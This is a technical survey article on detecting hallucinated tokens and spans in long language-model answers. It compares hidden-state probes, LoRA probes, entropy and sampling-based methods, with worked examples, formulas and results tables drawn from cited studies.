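# Token- and Span-Level Hallucination Detection During Long-Form Generation

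## What it means to detect a hallucination token by token

Token-level hallucination detection marks, word by word, which parts of a language model's answer the model has made up. A hallucination is a passage that reads as plausibly as the text around it but is false or lacks support, such as a court case that never took place, a wrong date of birth, or a citation to a paper nobody wrote. While coarser detectors produce one score or label for a whole sentence or answer, token- and span-level detectors score every small piece of the text. Some do this while the model is still writing, so a program can stop the answer or put a warning beside a doubtful name.

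### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, units of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token from that distribution and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of one-step probabilities:

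P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

In this loop, the model adds a year to a sentence by the same operation it uses to add a comma, and no step checks the tokens against facts about the world.

A language model turns its input into probabilities through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation as a running sum. The model keeps one vector of numbers for each token, and every layer adds something to it. The vector at a given layer is the token's hidden state. Part of what a layer adds comes from attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each token up to and including the current one, the model computes an attention weight, which determines how much that token contributes to the update. The weights are positive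 and sum to one. A layer has many sets of weights, one for each of its attention heads. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final hidden state into one number per vocabulary item, and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities.

Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its hidden state doesn't change as later tokens are generated. A detector can therefore read that state during generation and get the same information it would get from it after the text is finished.

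### Why one verdict on a long answer is of little use

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for short biographies and split each into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information. The biographies averaged about 35 atomic facts, or 4.4 per sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A rule that gives zero to any text with an error would score a biography with two thirds of its facts right the same as one with a tenth right.

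In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) took ChatGPT biographies labelled by FActScore and mapped the labels onto the individual words. The 157 biographies average 120 labelled units each, of which 15%, or about 18, are hallucinated. A warning that such a biography "contains errors" would be correct, but the reader would still have to check all 120 units. The hallucination rate also rose over the course of a sentence, from 9% in the first six words to 25% in the middle and 36% in the last six, so a false detail often follows a correct opening.

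These rates come from a 2023 model, but any long answer that is mostly right and a little wrong poses the same difficulty. The difficulty may even grow as models improve, because a few false claims are very hard for people to spot among many true ones, as Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*.

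### False, or unsupported by the source

Whether a passage is a hallucination depends on what it is checked against. A factual hallucination is false, or unsupported by any evidence, when checked against the world. A grounded hallucination is unsupported by a supplied source document, whether or not it is true. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the source document has 2001 as the year Google was founded, but the model answers 1998. The answer is correct, so a detector of factual hallucinations should let it pass, but a detector of grounded hallucinations should flag it because the document does not support it.

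Papers use different names for this distinction. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) contrasts factuality hallucinations with faithfulness hallucinations. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) calls them extrinsic and intrinsic. There, a statement is an extrinsic hallucination if the knowledge a model should have encountered in training does not support it, which is slightly different from the statement being false.

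A grounded hallucination can be checked against the document alone, but the evidence needed to check a factual one may be in any source or may not exist. Someone therefore has to decide how to label a detail that a search neither confirms nor refutes. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which builds detectors for invented names, dates and citations, counts such details as hallucinated.

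### Entities and claims

A span is a run of consecutive tokens that an annotator or a detector treats as one piece. An entity is a short checkable item in the text, such as a name, a date, a number, a place or a citation. A claim is a full statement that can be true or false, and it often relates several entities. Yeh and colleagues use the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia." It contains two claims, a true one about the date and a false one about the place, and the words "He was born" belong to both. The date and place entities do not overlap, and each has a definite first and last token. An entity counts as hallucinated when it is wrong in its sentence, even if it exists, as the town of Ramos Mejia does.

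Obeso and colleagues chose entities for this reason. By the time the model writes "Mejia", the preceding words have established that the name should be a birthplace, so a detector can score the tokens as they appear. But when a sentence opens with the detail ("In 1941 he…"), the model writes the date before it writes what happened that year, so no detector could determine at that point whether the date is wrong.

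Checking a claim usually means waiting for the sentence to end and then rewriting it. A search engine can do little with "She was a medallist", so a checker has to decontextualize the claim. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) defines a decontextualized claim as one that a reader can understand alone and that means the same alone as it did in context. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) show that replacing "She" with "Ann Jansson" may not be enough, because more than one person can have the same name, so the rewritten claim also identifies her as a Swedish footballer.

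The added words were never in the original sentence, so a verdict on the rewritten claim no longer corresponds to particular tokens in the original. The verdict can also flag correct tokens. In another of their examples, "The album was released in 2018" becomes a claim about the compilation album *Blackpink in Your Area*. If the evidence confirms the year but not that the album is a compilation, the whole claim fails, and the correct year is marked wrong too. In a controlled test, Gunjal and Durrett estimated that rewriting creates this kind of problem for about 6% of claims on average.

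The link between claims and tokens can be partly recovered. Fadeeva and colleagues extract claims and then match each one to the words it came from. If a token belongs to both a reliable and an unreliable claim, they leave it unmarked.

Entity detection has its own weakness, because many errors lie in the relation between two real things. One span in the data of Obeso and colleagues attributes the U.S. Senate's failure to ratify an agreement to the resistance of one senator, Henry Jackson. The Senate and the senator both existed, so if the statement is false, the error isn't in either name. The model that labelled their data tended to mark the whole phrase in such cases. These cases are a minority, since the median span was five tokens long and nine in ten had no more than thirteen. Obeso and colleagues argue that a false claim typically contains an invented or misused entity, which would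 let an entity detector catch most false claims indirectly.

### Scores, thresholds and metrics

Formally, an answer is a sequence of tokens t₁, …, tₙ, and a detector gives each token tᵢ a score pᵢ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated span. The labels usually attach to spans, so an evaluation needs a rule that leads from token scores to a span score. Obeso and colleagues use the span-max rule, which takes the highest score of any token in the span:

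score(s) = max pᵢ, over all tokens i in s

In the phrase "born in 2002", perhaps only the final digits are wrong, so one high score on those digits should be enough to flag the whole span. Yeh and colleagues average the token scores, which can hide a single high score among low ones. Using the maximum score avoids this but can cause false alarms, because a longer span has more chances to contain a stray high score.

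Take an invented sentence: "The Larkfield Bridge opened in 1931 to a design by Ingrid Dahl." Suppose the bridge and the year are right but the designer is made up. A detector might return the scores below, with all remaining tokens under 0.1.

| Entity | Token scores | Highest | Average | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield Bridge | Lark 0.12, field 0.07, Bridge 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.08 | correct |
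| 1931 | 19 0.20, 31 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.31 | correct |
| Ingrid Dahl | Ing 0.35, rid 0.18, Dah 0.83, l 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.45 | hallucinated |

A threshold determines which scores are flagged. At 0.5, the span-max rule correctly flags "Ingrid Dahl" and clears the other two entities. Averaging at the same threshold misses the invented name. If the threshold drops to 0.4, the span-max rule also flags the correct year, a false positive.

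Outside an evaluation, the detector has no list of entities. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) therefore build spans from the scores by keeping every token above the threshold and joining adjacent tokens into one span. At a threshold of 0.4, this yields two spans in the bridge sentence, "31" and "Dahl".

Three kinds of figures recur in the literature. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random hallucinated item gets a higher score than a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. In the bridge sentence, the invented name scores higher than both correct entities, so the AUC over these three items is 1.0. AUC does not require choosing a threshold. Recall at 10% false positives is the share of hallucinated items the detector catches when its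 threshold is set so that it wrongly flags one correct item in ten.

At the same 10% false positive rate, a larger share of a detector's warnings are false when errors are rarer. Suppose a detector with 70% recall runs on a biography with 18 wrong units and 102 right ones. It flags about 13 of the wrong units and 10 of the right ones, so over 40% of its warnings are false. In an answer of the same length with only two wrong units, nearly all the warnings would be false.

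Min, Pang and colleagues count individual tokens. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags, and F1 combines the two as 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall). In the example, a threshold of 0.5 flags one token, "Dah". Precision is 1.0, but recall is 0.25 because the invented name has four tokens, so F1 is 0.4. The span-max rule scored the same output as a complete success. Token-level F1 and entity-level recall are therefore not comparable, even for the same detector on the same text. F1 also doesn't work for an answer without errors, which has no hallucinated tokens to find. For such answers, Min, Pang and colleagues report the share of tokens that the detector correctly leaves unflagged.

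All of these figures inherit the errors in the labels they rest on.

### During writing or afterwards

A streaming detector scores each token using only the text written so far. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, requires that the decision whether to raise an alarm at token t use only the features of tokens 1 to t. In the bridge sentence, an alarm with a threshold of 0.5 would go off at "Dah", two tokens after the invented name begins, and that gap is the detection delay. A detector that reads finished text can also use a later sentence that contradicts an earlier one, and it can take longer to run. But by then the reader may have already seen the error, and the model may have written more sentences that rely on it.

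The slower alternative is a pipeline that extracts claims, searches for evidence and verifies each claim against it. In FActScore, a language model splits the answer into atomic facts, a retrieval system fetches passages from Wikipedia, and a language model judges whether the passages support each fact. The score is the share of supported facts. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, queries a web search engine instead, according to *ElementCheck* (2026). *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that VeriScore, a similar pipeline, took about 100 seconds to check an average answer of 14 sentences, using 14 extraction calls, 23 searches and 23 verification calls. VeriFastScore itself searches once per sentence and does the extraction and judging in a single model call, which makes it 6.6 times faster, at roughly 15 seconds an answer. It still starts only when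 the answer is complete, and it returns a list of claims without marking tokens. The pipelines do give readers evidence they can inspect, and they can catch false relations between real entities.

### Three views of where to look

Researchers disagree about which signal a detector should use if it doesn't run a search. Some use the model's hidden states. Obeso and colleagues train a linear probe, a classifier that turns a weighted sum of the numbers in one hidden state into a probability, and run it as the model writes. Others use the attention weights and next-token probabilities that the model computes anyway, reasoning that a model inventing a detail spreads its probability over many alternatives or attends to the text in an unusual way. Fadeeva and colleagues use probabilities, and *The Map of Misbelief* uses attention. A third group has a separate model read the text, as Min, Pang and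 colleagues do. This approach needs no access to the internals of the model that wrote the answer, whereas the other two need either that access or a second, open model to run the text through.

The views differ on questions of evidence. Testing any of them requires labels, whose accuracy is uncertain. A signal from inside one model may not carry over to another, or from biographies to medicine or mathematics. Detectors differ in how many tokens they let through before they react and in how often they interrupt a correct answer. It is also unclear whether any of their scores is reliable enough to use for stopping a model mid-sentence, repairing its text, or training it to invent less.

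## First view: the model's hidden states carry the signal

Each hidden state in Llama-3.3-70B, an open 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, consists of 8,192 numbers. The final step, which turns these numbers into next-token probabilities, loses information that doesn't affect the choice of the next token. Suppose a model has just written "She was born in" and spreads its probability over many continuations. It may lack the birth year, or it may have the year, the month and the town and be equally likely to write any of them next. The probabilities can look the same in both cases. According to the first view, the hidden states still differ, and a very simple classifier can detect the difference.

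Research on the inner workings of language models gives a reason to expect hidden states to carry a signal of hallucination. Obeso and colleagues cite studies that found directions in the hidden states, meaning particular weighted sums of their values, that track whether a model knows an entity. The same directions also influence whether the model answers a question or declines it.

### What a linear probe measures

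A linear probe computes its probability for token i as follows:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here hᵢ is the hidden state of token i at one chosen layer, w holds one weight for each number in hᵢ, and b is a constant. The probability is 0.5 when w·hᵢ + b is 0, and 0.88 when it is 2. Training adjusts only w and b, a total of 8,193 numbers for Llama-3.3-70B, and leaves the language model unchanged.

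The model already computes hᵢ to generate its next token, so the probe adds only one short calculation per token. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which applies linear probes to models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, reports that this calculation takes under half a millisecond.

A linear probe also makes a good result easier to interpret. *Grounding Probes* explains that a linear probe can recover only what the hidden states already encode linearly, whereas a probe with several layers may compute the answer itself. If a linear probe separates invented details from correct ones, most of the computation that distinguishes them has happened inside the language model.

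Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied this signal in three models of about 7 billion parameters, using matched pairs of examples from three datasets. On average, the hidden states of hallucinated examples were shifted away from those of non-hallucinated examples, mostly along a single direction. When the researchers removed that direction, detection fell to chance. They limit the finding to this controlled, paired setting. A long answer is a harder test because topic and wording change from sentence to sentence.

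### Early evidence from answers based on a source

CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) ran an early token-level test in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* They studied grounded hallucinations in three tasks, with Llama 2 13B summarizing news articles, replying in conversations using a supplied sentence of background knowledge, and describing restaurants from lists of attributes. In one summary, the model wrote "six to 11" hurricanes where the article had six to nine. Three annotators marked the smallest stretch of text that would have to change, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two marked it.

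Each layer of the model has two parts, an attention step and a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. CH-Wang and colleagues trained a linear probe on the output of each part. They also built an attention-pooling probe, which can look back over the answer. It learns a vector q, uses it to weight all hidden states up to the current token, and classifies their average:

h̄ᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · hₖ), with j and k running from 1 to i

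pᵢ = σ(w · h̄ᵢ)

A further model, the ensemble, combined the outputs of the separate probes from all layers.

The scoring metric was a version of F1 that gives partial credit when a flagged span overlaps a marked one. A linear probe on the best single layer scored 0.52 on summaries, 0.77 on conversations and 0.54 on restaurant descriptions. Pooling and combining layers added only two to four points. A professional annotator who had not helped label the data scored 0.40, 0.84 and 0.56 against the same labels. The probes therefore did about as well as the annotator overall and clearly better on summaries, where the annotator had to check each statement against a long article. The result on conversations is weaker than it looks, because hallucinated text is so common there that random guessing at a tuned rate scores 0.75.

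The probes reached 95% of their best performance by layer 4 of 40 and usually peaked between layers 10 and 20. Details that the source didn't mention were easier to detect than details that contradicted it.

The study also compared training on organic hallucinations, which are errors the model made while writing, with training on synthetic ones. To make the synthetic ones, the researchers started from correct human-written answers and created a mismatch, either by using summaries that others had edited or by changing the source. In one case they replaced a source sentence about Elvis Presley as a cultural icon with one that placed him among the least-known musicians of the century, which turned a faithful reply into a hallucination. Synthetic data are attractive because the location of each error is known in advance. The table gives the pooling ensemble's F1 for deciding whether an answer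 contains any hallucination.

| Training data | Test data | News summaries | Conversations | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | Organic | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Synthetic | Organic | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Organic | Synthetic | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Probes do very well when trained and tested on synthetic errors, but a detector has to find organic ones. On restaurant descriptions, the probe trained on synthetic errors scored 0.71 on organic errors, the same as random guessing at a tuned rate. On summaries, the probe trained on organic errors missed most of the synthetic ones. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that synthetic errors differ in kind from the ones models make, although the summaries with synthetic errors also came with different annotation instructions. Which model wrote the text seems to matter less, since probes on Llama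 2 7B and 70B did about as well on the 13B model's answers.

A probe therefore needs labelled examples of real model errors. In this study it needed them for each task, because the probes also transferred poorly between tasks.

### From source documents to the model's memory

In these experiments, the prompt contained the evidence, so a hidden state could reflect a mismatch between the answer and the source. Obeso and colleagues tested whether hidden states still signal invented details when a model answers from memory, with no document to compare against.

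The prompts ask for long answers full of names, numbers and dates. Some came from LongFact, a set of 2,280 fact-seeking prompts, and the rest from an extension about ten times larger that includes biographies, court cases and requests for citations. A language model with web search labelled the entities in the answers. The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, with about 25,000 labelled answers for training.

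The linear probe described above reads the hidden state at 95% of the model's depth, rounded down, which is layer 76 of 80 in the larger model and layer 30 of 32 in the smaller one. Other researchers have settled on earlier layers in the smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) used an automatic search that selected layer 22. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that performance peaked near layer 14 on questions that invite common misconceptions. The datasets and probes differ, so these results don't establish one best layer, but they are consistent with Lee and colleagues' observation that the signal extends over a band of neighboring layers.

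### Why the loss looks for the worst token in a span

Training requires a loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the labels. The usual choice for a yes-or-no label is binary cross-entropy, or BCE. If the label is 1 (hallucinated), the loss for a score p is −log p. If the label is 0, it is −log(1 − p). The loss is largest when a score is confident but wrong.

The labels belong to whole spans, though, so every token in "born in 2002" gets the label 1 even if only the "02" is wrong. Suppose the model splits the phrase into "born", "in", "20" and "02", and compare two invented sets of scores:

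| Detector | born | in | 20 | 02 | Sum of token losses | Loss on highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 8.40 | 0.11 |
| Smeared | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.04 | 0.51 |

The precise detector gives the error a high score and the harmless words low ones. Its token-by-token loss is still four times that of the smeared detector, and nearly all of that loss comes from "born", "in" and "20". Training on this loss would raise the scores of words that are just as common in correct sentences. The loss on the highest score correctly ranks the precise detector above the smeared one. For a hallucinated span, this loss is small as long as one token scores high. If the year were correct, the label would be 0, and the loss would be small only if all four tokens scored low.

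Obeso and colleagues combine the two:

L = (1 − ω) · Σᵢ wᵢ · BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ over the tokens in s)

The first sum runs over all tokens i and the second over all labelled spans s. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. At the start, the highest-scoring token in a span is arbitrary, so a loss that adjusted only that token would improve the probe little. The token-wise sum trains the probe at every position. Later, the span-max sum gradually replaces it and concentrates the score on the most informative token in each span.

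Most words in an answer lie outside any labelled entity, so the token weight wᵢ counts tokens inside a labelled span ten times as much as the others. In an answer of 500 tokens with 100 inside labelled spans, this raises the spans' share of the total weight from 20% to 71%. The weighting also reduces the effect of missed labels. If the annotating model overlooked an invented name, the probe is penalized only slightly for flagging it.

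When ω reaches 1, the first sum disappears, so nothing penalizes high scores outside the labelled spans. The published AUC figures also cover only labelled entities, so they don't measure how often the probe flags ordinary words.

Liang and Wang offer some independent support for a span term. They trained probes on the same kind of data with a four-part loss that included a softer version of the span-max term. Removing that part lowered the AUC by only 0.013 but lowered recall at 10% false positives by 0.17. A span term may therefore matter most for a detector that must keep false alarms low.

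### Letting the model adapt to the probe

A linear probe only reads the hidden states, while the LoRA probe of Obeso and colleagues also changes them to make the signal easier to read. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a model's weight matrices unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to each one it adapts. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the two thin matrices have about 131,000 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in the original. Obeso and colleagues insert adapters in all layers before the probe and train them together with it.

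The LoRA probe is still a streaming detector, because the adapted model produces the text and the scores in the same pass. Its results are weaker evidence about what an ordinary model encodes, since the adapters may learn to compute part of the hallucination signal.

### Results on long answers

The table compares both probes with three measures of uncertainty on the LongFact prompts. Perplexity and entropy come from the next-token probabilities. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across ten continuations that the model generates from just before the entity. The table reports recall at a 10% false positive rate.

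| Method | AUC, Llama-3.1-8B | Recall, Llama-3.1-8B | AUC, Llama-3.3-70B | Recall, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Entropy | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

On the larger model, the LoRA probe catches 72% of hallucinated entities at this false positive rate, the linear probe 65% and semantic entropy 39%. The linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged, accounts for most of the improvement over the uncertainty measures. The pattern holds for three other models, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, although each probe was trained on only 2,000 of its own model's answers. On LongFact, their linear probes have AUCs of 0.82 to 0.85, and their LoRA probes 0.87 to 0.89.

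Obeso and colleagues computed the AUC separately for dates, people, organizations and other types of detail in Llama-3.1-8B's answers, to check whether the probe had merely learned which types tend to be wrong. If models invent citations more often than countries, for example, a detector could do fairly well by flagging all citations. The AUC was similar across types, so the probe does separate wrong dates from right ones. But a breakdown by type can't rule out that the probe is responding to how obscure a subject is, in which case it would flag every detail about a little-known person, including the true ones.

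The probes also need far less computation than repeated sampling. For an answer with 100 entities, semantic entropy requires 1,000 extra continuations, and another model then has to compare their meanings. *Simple Factuality Probes* (2025) reports that light probes on the hidden states of open models with up to 405 billion parameters performed about as well as methods that sample many answers, with up to 100 times less computation. This comparison is with sampling, so it doesn't show that one kind of probe is better than another.

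### Asking the model about its own sentences

Asking a model whether its answer contains a hallucination may be simpler than reading its hidden states, but it worked poorly on long answers when Obeso and colleagues tested it. They showed each Llama model its own answer, quoted a sentence from it, and asked whether the sentence contained a hallucination, yes or no. They used only sentences whose labelled entities were all correct or all hallucinated. The AUC was 0.58 to 0.68, though the method worked much better on short trivia answers.

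The researchers had tried several prompts and kept the format that worked best. They also fine-tuned the models to answer this question, using their own labels, but this helped only slightly. The probes learned from thousands of labelled answers while the uncertainty measures used none, so part of the probes' lead over those measures could come from training. But the fine-tuned models also had labels and still did poorly, which suggests that training alone doesn't explain the lead.

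This experiment doesn't show that models in general can't judge their own text. Both Llama models date from 2024, and the larger one did considerably better. Obeso and colleagues also mention letting the models reason before answering as a possible improvement, which the experiment didn't do.

### When the detector changes the model it watches

Unlike the linear probe, the LoRA probe can change the text the model generates, because its adapters alter the model's hidden states. It would be a poor choice of detector if it made the answers worse.

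Obeso and colleagues measured the damage on Llama-3.1-8B in three ways. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the next-token probabilities of the adapted model, P, with those of the original, Q:

KL = Σᵥ P(v) · log(P(v) / Q(v)), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Another measure is the win rate on a set of difficult user requests, where GPT-4.1 chose between the adapted and original models' answers, so 50% means no difference in quality. The last measure is accuracy on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice exam questions.

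To limit the damage, they added a penalty to the training loss:

L_total = (1 − λ) · L_probe + λ · L_penalty

The penalty can be the KL divergence itself or the ordinary language-modeling loss, which measures how well the model predicts the next token.

| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
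| LoRA, language-modeling penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, language-modeling penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

The objection is justified when no penalty is used. The adapted model then loses nearly two thirds of the comparisons and scores more than seven points lower on MMLU. A KL penalty with λ = 0.5 restores both measures to their original levels, and the probe keeps about 90% of its advantage over the linear probe.

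Most of the experiments, however, used the language-modeling penalty with λ = 0.01, which left the 8B model's win rate at 34.4%. The detector that reached an AUC of 0.90 on Llama-3.3-70B may therefore have changed the model's writing. The trade-off between detection and writing quality has been published only for the 8B model. Preserving the 70B model's writing would probably lower its AUC slightly too, but nobody has shown by how much.

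The changes under little or no penalty weren't always for the worse. In a few examples with the probe attached to the last layer, the adapted models became more cautious. When asked about a referee, the original Llama-3.3-70B confidently gave a wrong name. The adapted model also gave a wrong name but added that it couldn't confirm the answer. Obeso and colleagues present these cases as anecdotes.

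### Do more complex probes read more?

LoRA changes the hidden states and keeps the probe linear. Liang and Wang instead left the states unchanged and used a more powerful classifier, a multilayer perceptron (MLP). This small neural network passes the hidden state through several steps with nonlinear functions between them, but it reads only one layer of the language model. They attached it to Qwen2.5-7B and compared it with a linear probe on the labelled LongFact answers.

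The MLP raised the AUC from 0.902 to 0.953, but it raised recall at 10% false positives only from 0.689 to 0.702. It thus ranks tokens better overall but catches only about one more in every hundred hallucinated tokens at the threshold where a detector might operate. On the extended set of prompts, its recall at 10% false positives was three points higher than the linear probe's. At the probes' default thresholds on that set, however, the MLP's recall was 0.08, against 0.58 for the linear probe, so the MLP would need a new threshold before anyone could use its scores.

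These figures aren't comparable with those of Obeso and colleagues, who score entities rather than tokens. In Liang and Wang's results, the accuracy column also matches the AUC column to four decimal places in every row, although the two measures would rarely be equal. At least one column is probably wrong, which weakens the evidence for the gain in AUC.

Other comparisons found that nonlinear probes add little. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* compared linear and MLP probes on 12 model-dataset combinations, using models compressed to use less memory. The difference in AUC was at most 0.005 in ten of them and never more than 0.01. Lee and colleagues tried twelve probes with more elaborate designs, and none beat a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights, which had an AUC of 0.952. Their analysis suggests that complex probes help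 mainly because limited data makes it hard to estimate how thousands of hidden-state values vary together, a problem that a well-regularized linear probe also solves.

Neither of these comparisons concerns entities in long answers, so they don't refute Liang and Wang. But they make it more likely that the loss, the labels and the regularization matter more than the probe's architecture. Liang and Wang's ablations also support this. When they removed the part of the loss that concentrates training on difficult tokens, the AUC fell by 0.37, several times the MLP's gain over the linear probe.

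### Signals from mixture-of-experts models

The Llama models in these studies are dense, so every token passes through the whole network. Many newer open models instead use a mixture of experts. In each layer, a router selects a few small networks, called experts, for each token and combines their outputs. Gemma 4 26B, for instance, has 128 experts in a layer and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that is always active.

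Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, tested whether these choices help to detect hallucinations. Their detector, InnerExpert, measures how undecided the router is, using the entropy of its probabilities gⱼ over the experts:

H = −Σⱼ gⱼ · log gⱼ

The detector also measures how closely the chosen experts' outputs agree and the effective number of experts used in the answer so far. This number is 1 / Σⱼ uⱼ², where uⱼ is expert j's share of the work, so it equals 2 if two experts have each done half. The detector adds summary scores for the hidden states and attention, then passes all of these features from every layer to a small classifier. For Gemma 4, that is 4,470 numbers per token.

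The best classifiers reached a token-level AUC of 0.75 on Gemma 4 and 0.76 on the smaller OLMoE, compared with 0.55 and 0.64 for the strongest single ordinary signal on each model. The signals had to be combined because no single routing signal worked well on both models. Router entropy alone had an AUC of 0.57 on OLMoE and 0.45 on Gemma 4, worse than guessing.

Fonseca and colleagues did not run a linear probe on the raw hidden states, so it is unknown what the routing signals would add to one. In the closest comparison, which scored whole answers, InnerExpert had an AUC of 0.91 on Gemma 4 and 0.88 on OLMoE. HaluNet, a trained detector that combines hidden states with token probabilities, had 0.90 and 0.85. The answers were at most 65 tokens long, so the experiment also does not show how the signals behave over several paragraphs. Reading the experts slows generation, which took about three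 times as long with InnerExpert running.

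## Second view: attention and next-token probabilities carry the signal

The probes of the first view need thousands of answers in which a person or a model with web search has checked every name and date. According to the second view, a detector needs few labels or none, because attention and next-token probabilities, which the model computes anyway, change when it hallucinates. When a model hasn't learned a person's birth year, it spreads probability over many plausible years. When its summary departs from the source article, it attends less to the article and more to the words it has just generated. Next-token probabilities are also easier to obtain than hidden states, since some companies return them with the text.

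### Entropy and perplexity

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at one step:

Hᵢ = −Σᵥ P(v) · log P(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Token perplexity depends only on the token that ends up in the text:

PPLᵢ = 1 / P(tᵢ)

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with the sentence "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates", where a model gives "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1. The entropy is 0.90 whichever word the model picks, while the perplexity is 1.7 for "raise" and 10 for "hold". If "raise" had a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each, the entropy would be 0.11.

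On short questions with a single answer, these scores can match a trained probe. Obeso and colleagues found that on trivia questions, entropy had an AUC of 0.94 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.92 for the linear probe. On the 70B model, the probe was clearly better, with an AUC of 0.95 compared with 0.84 for entropy. The test set was easy because it included only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five. On long answers, entropy performed worse than the probes on both models.

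The best recent case for entropy comes from Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*. Their Calibrated Entropy Score starts from a collection of correct answers and records the entropy of every token in them. For any value z, F(z) is the share of those tokens with an entropy of z or less. The score of a new answer combines its mean and its maximum entropy:

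CES = √(F(mean entropy) · F(maximum entropy))

If the mean exceeds 70% of the reference values and the maximum exceeds 99% of them, the score is 0.83. Without labels, one can build F from all answers, right and wrong, which distorts F only slightly if hallucinated answers are rare. On eight question-answering datasets and ten models, some available only through an API, the score beat the other methods that need one pass and no access to the model's internals. It did about as well as methods that generate many answers.

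The answers were short, and each received one score. Villani and colleagues also prove that the error rates fall exponentially as answers get longer, but they assume that all token entropies in an answer are drawn independently from one distribution, either the one for correct answers or the one for hallucinated answers. A long biography with one wrong date doesn't fit this assumption. Nearly all its tokens are correct, so the wrong date barely changes the mean entropy.

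### Sampling ten continuations of a span

Entropy over tokens also counts differences in wording. It can be high when a model's probability is split between "the United States" and "America", even though both give the same answer. Semantic entropy is meant to ignore such differences by comparing meanings, and Obeso and colleagues adapted it from whole answers to single entities.

They cut the answer off just before the entity and have the model write ten continuations, each up to twice as long as the entity. GPT-4.1 then compares the continuations in pairs and links two of them if each implies the other. Linked continuations form a cluster c, and the score is the entropy over the clusters:

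H = −Σ p(c) · log p(c), where p(c) is the share of the ten continuations in cluster c

When the invented bridge sentence from earlier is cut off after "to a design by", the score is 0 if all ten continuations name the same designer. If four name one designer, three another, two a third and one a fourth, the score is 1.28. The highest possible score is log 10, or 2.30.

Ten continuations make 45 pairs, so an answer with 100 entities needs up to 4,500 comparisons on top of the 1,000 extra continuations. The method also requires each entity's starting point and length, which aren't available until the model has written it. A streaming detector would therefore have to stop at each entity, go back and wait for the samples. Sampling also doesn't remove all harmless variation, since a continuation with a birth date and one with a birthplace fall into different clusters even if the model can state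 both facts correctly.

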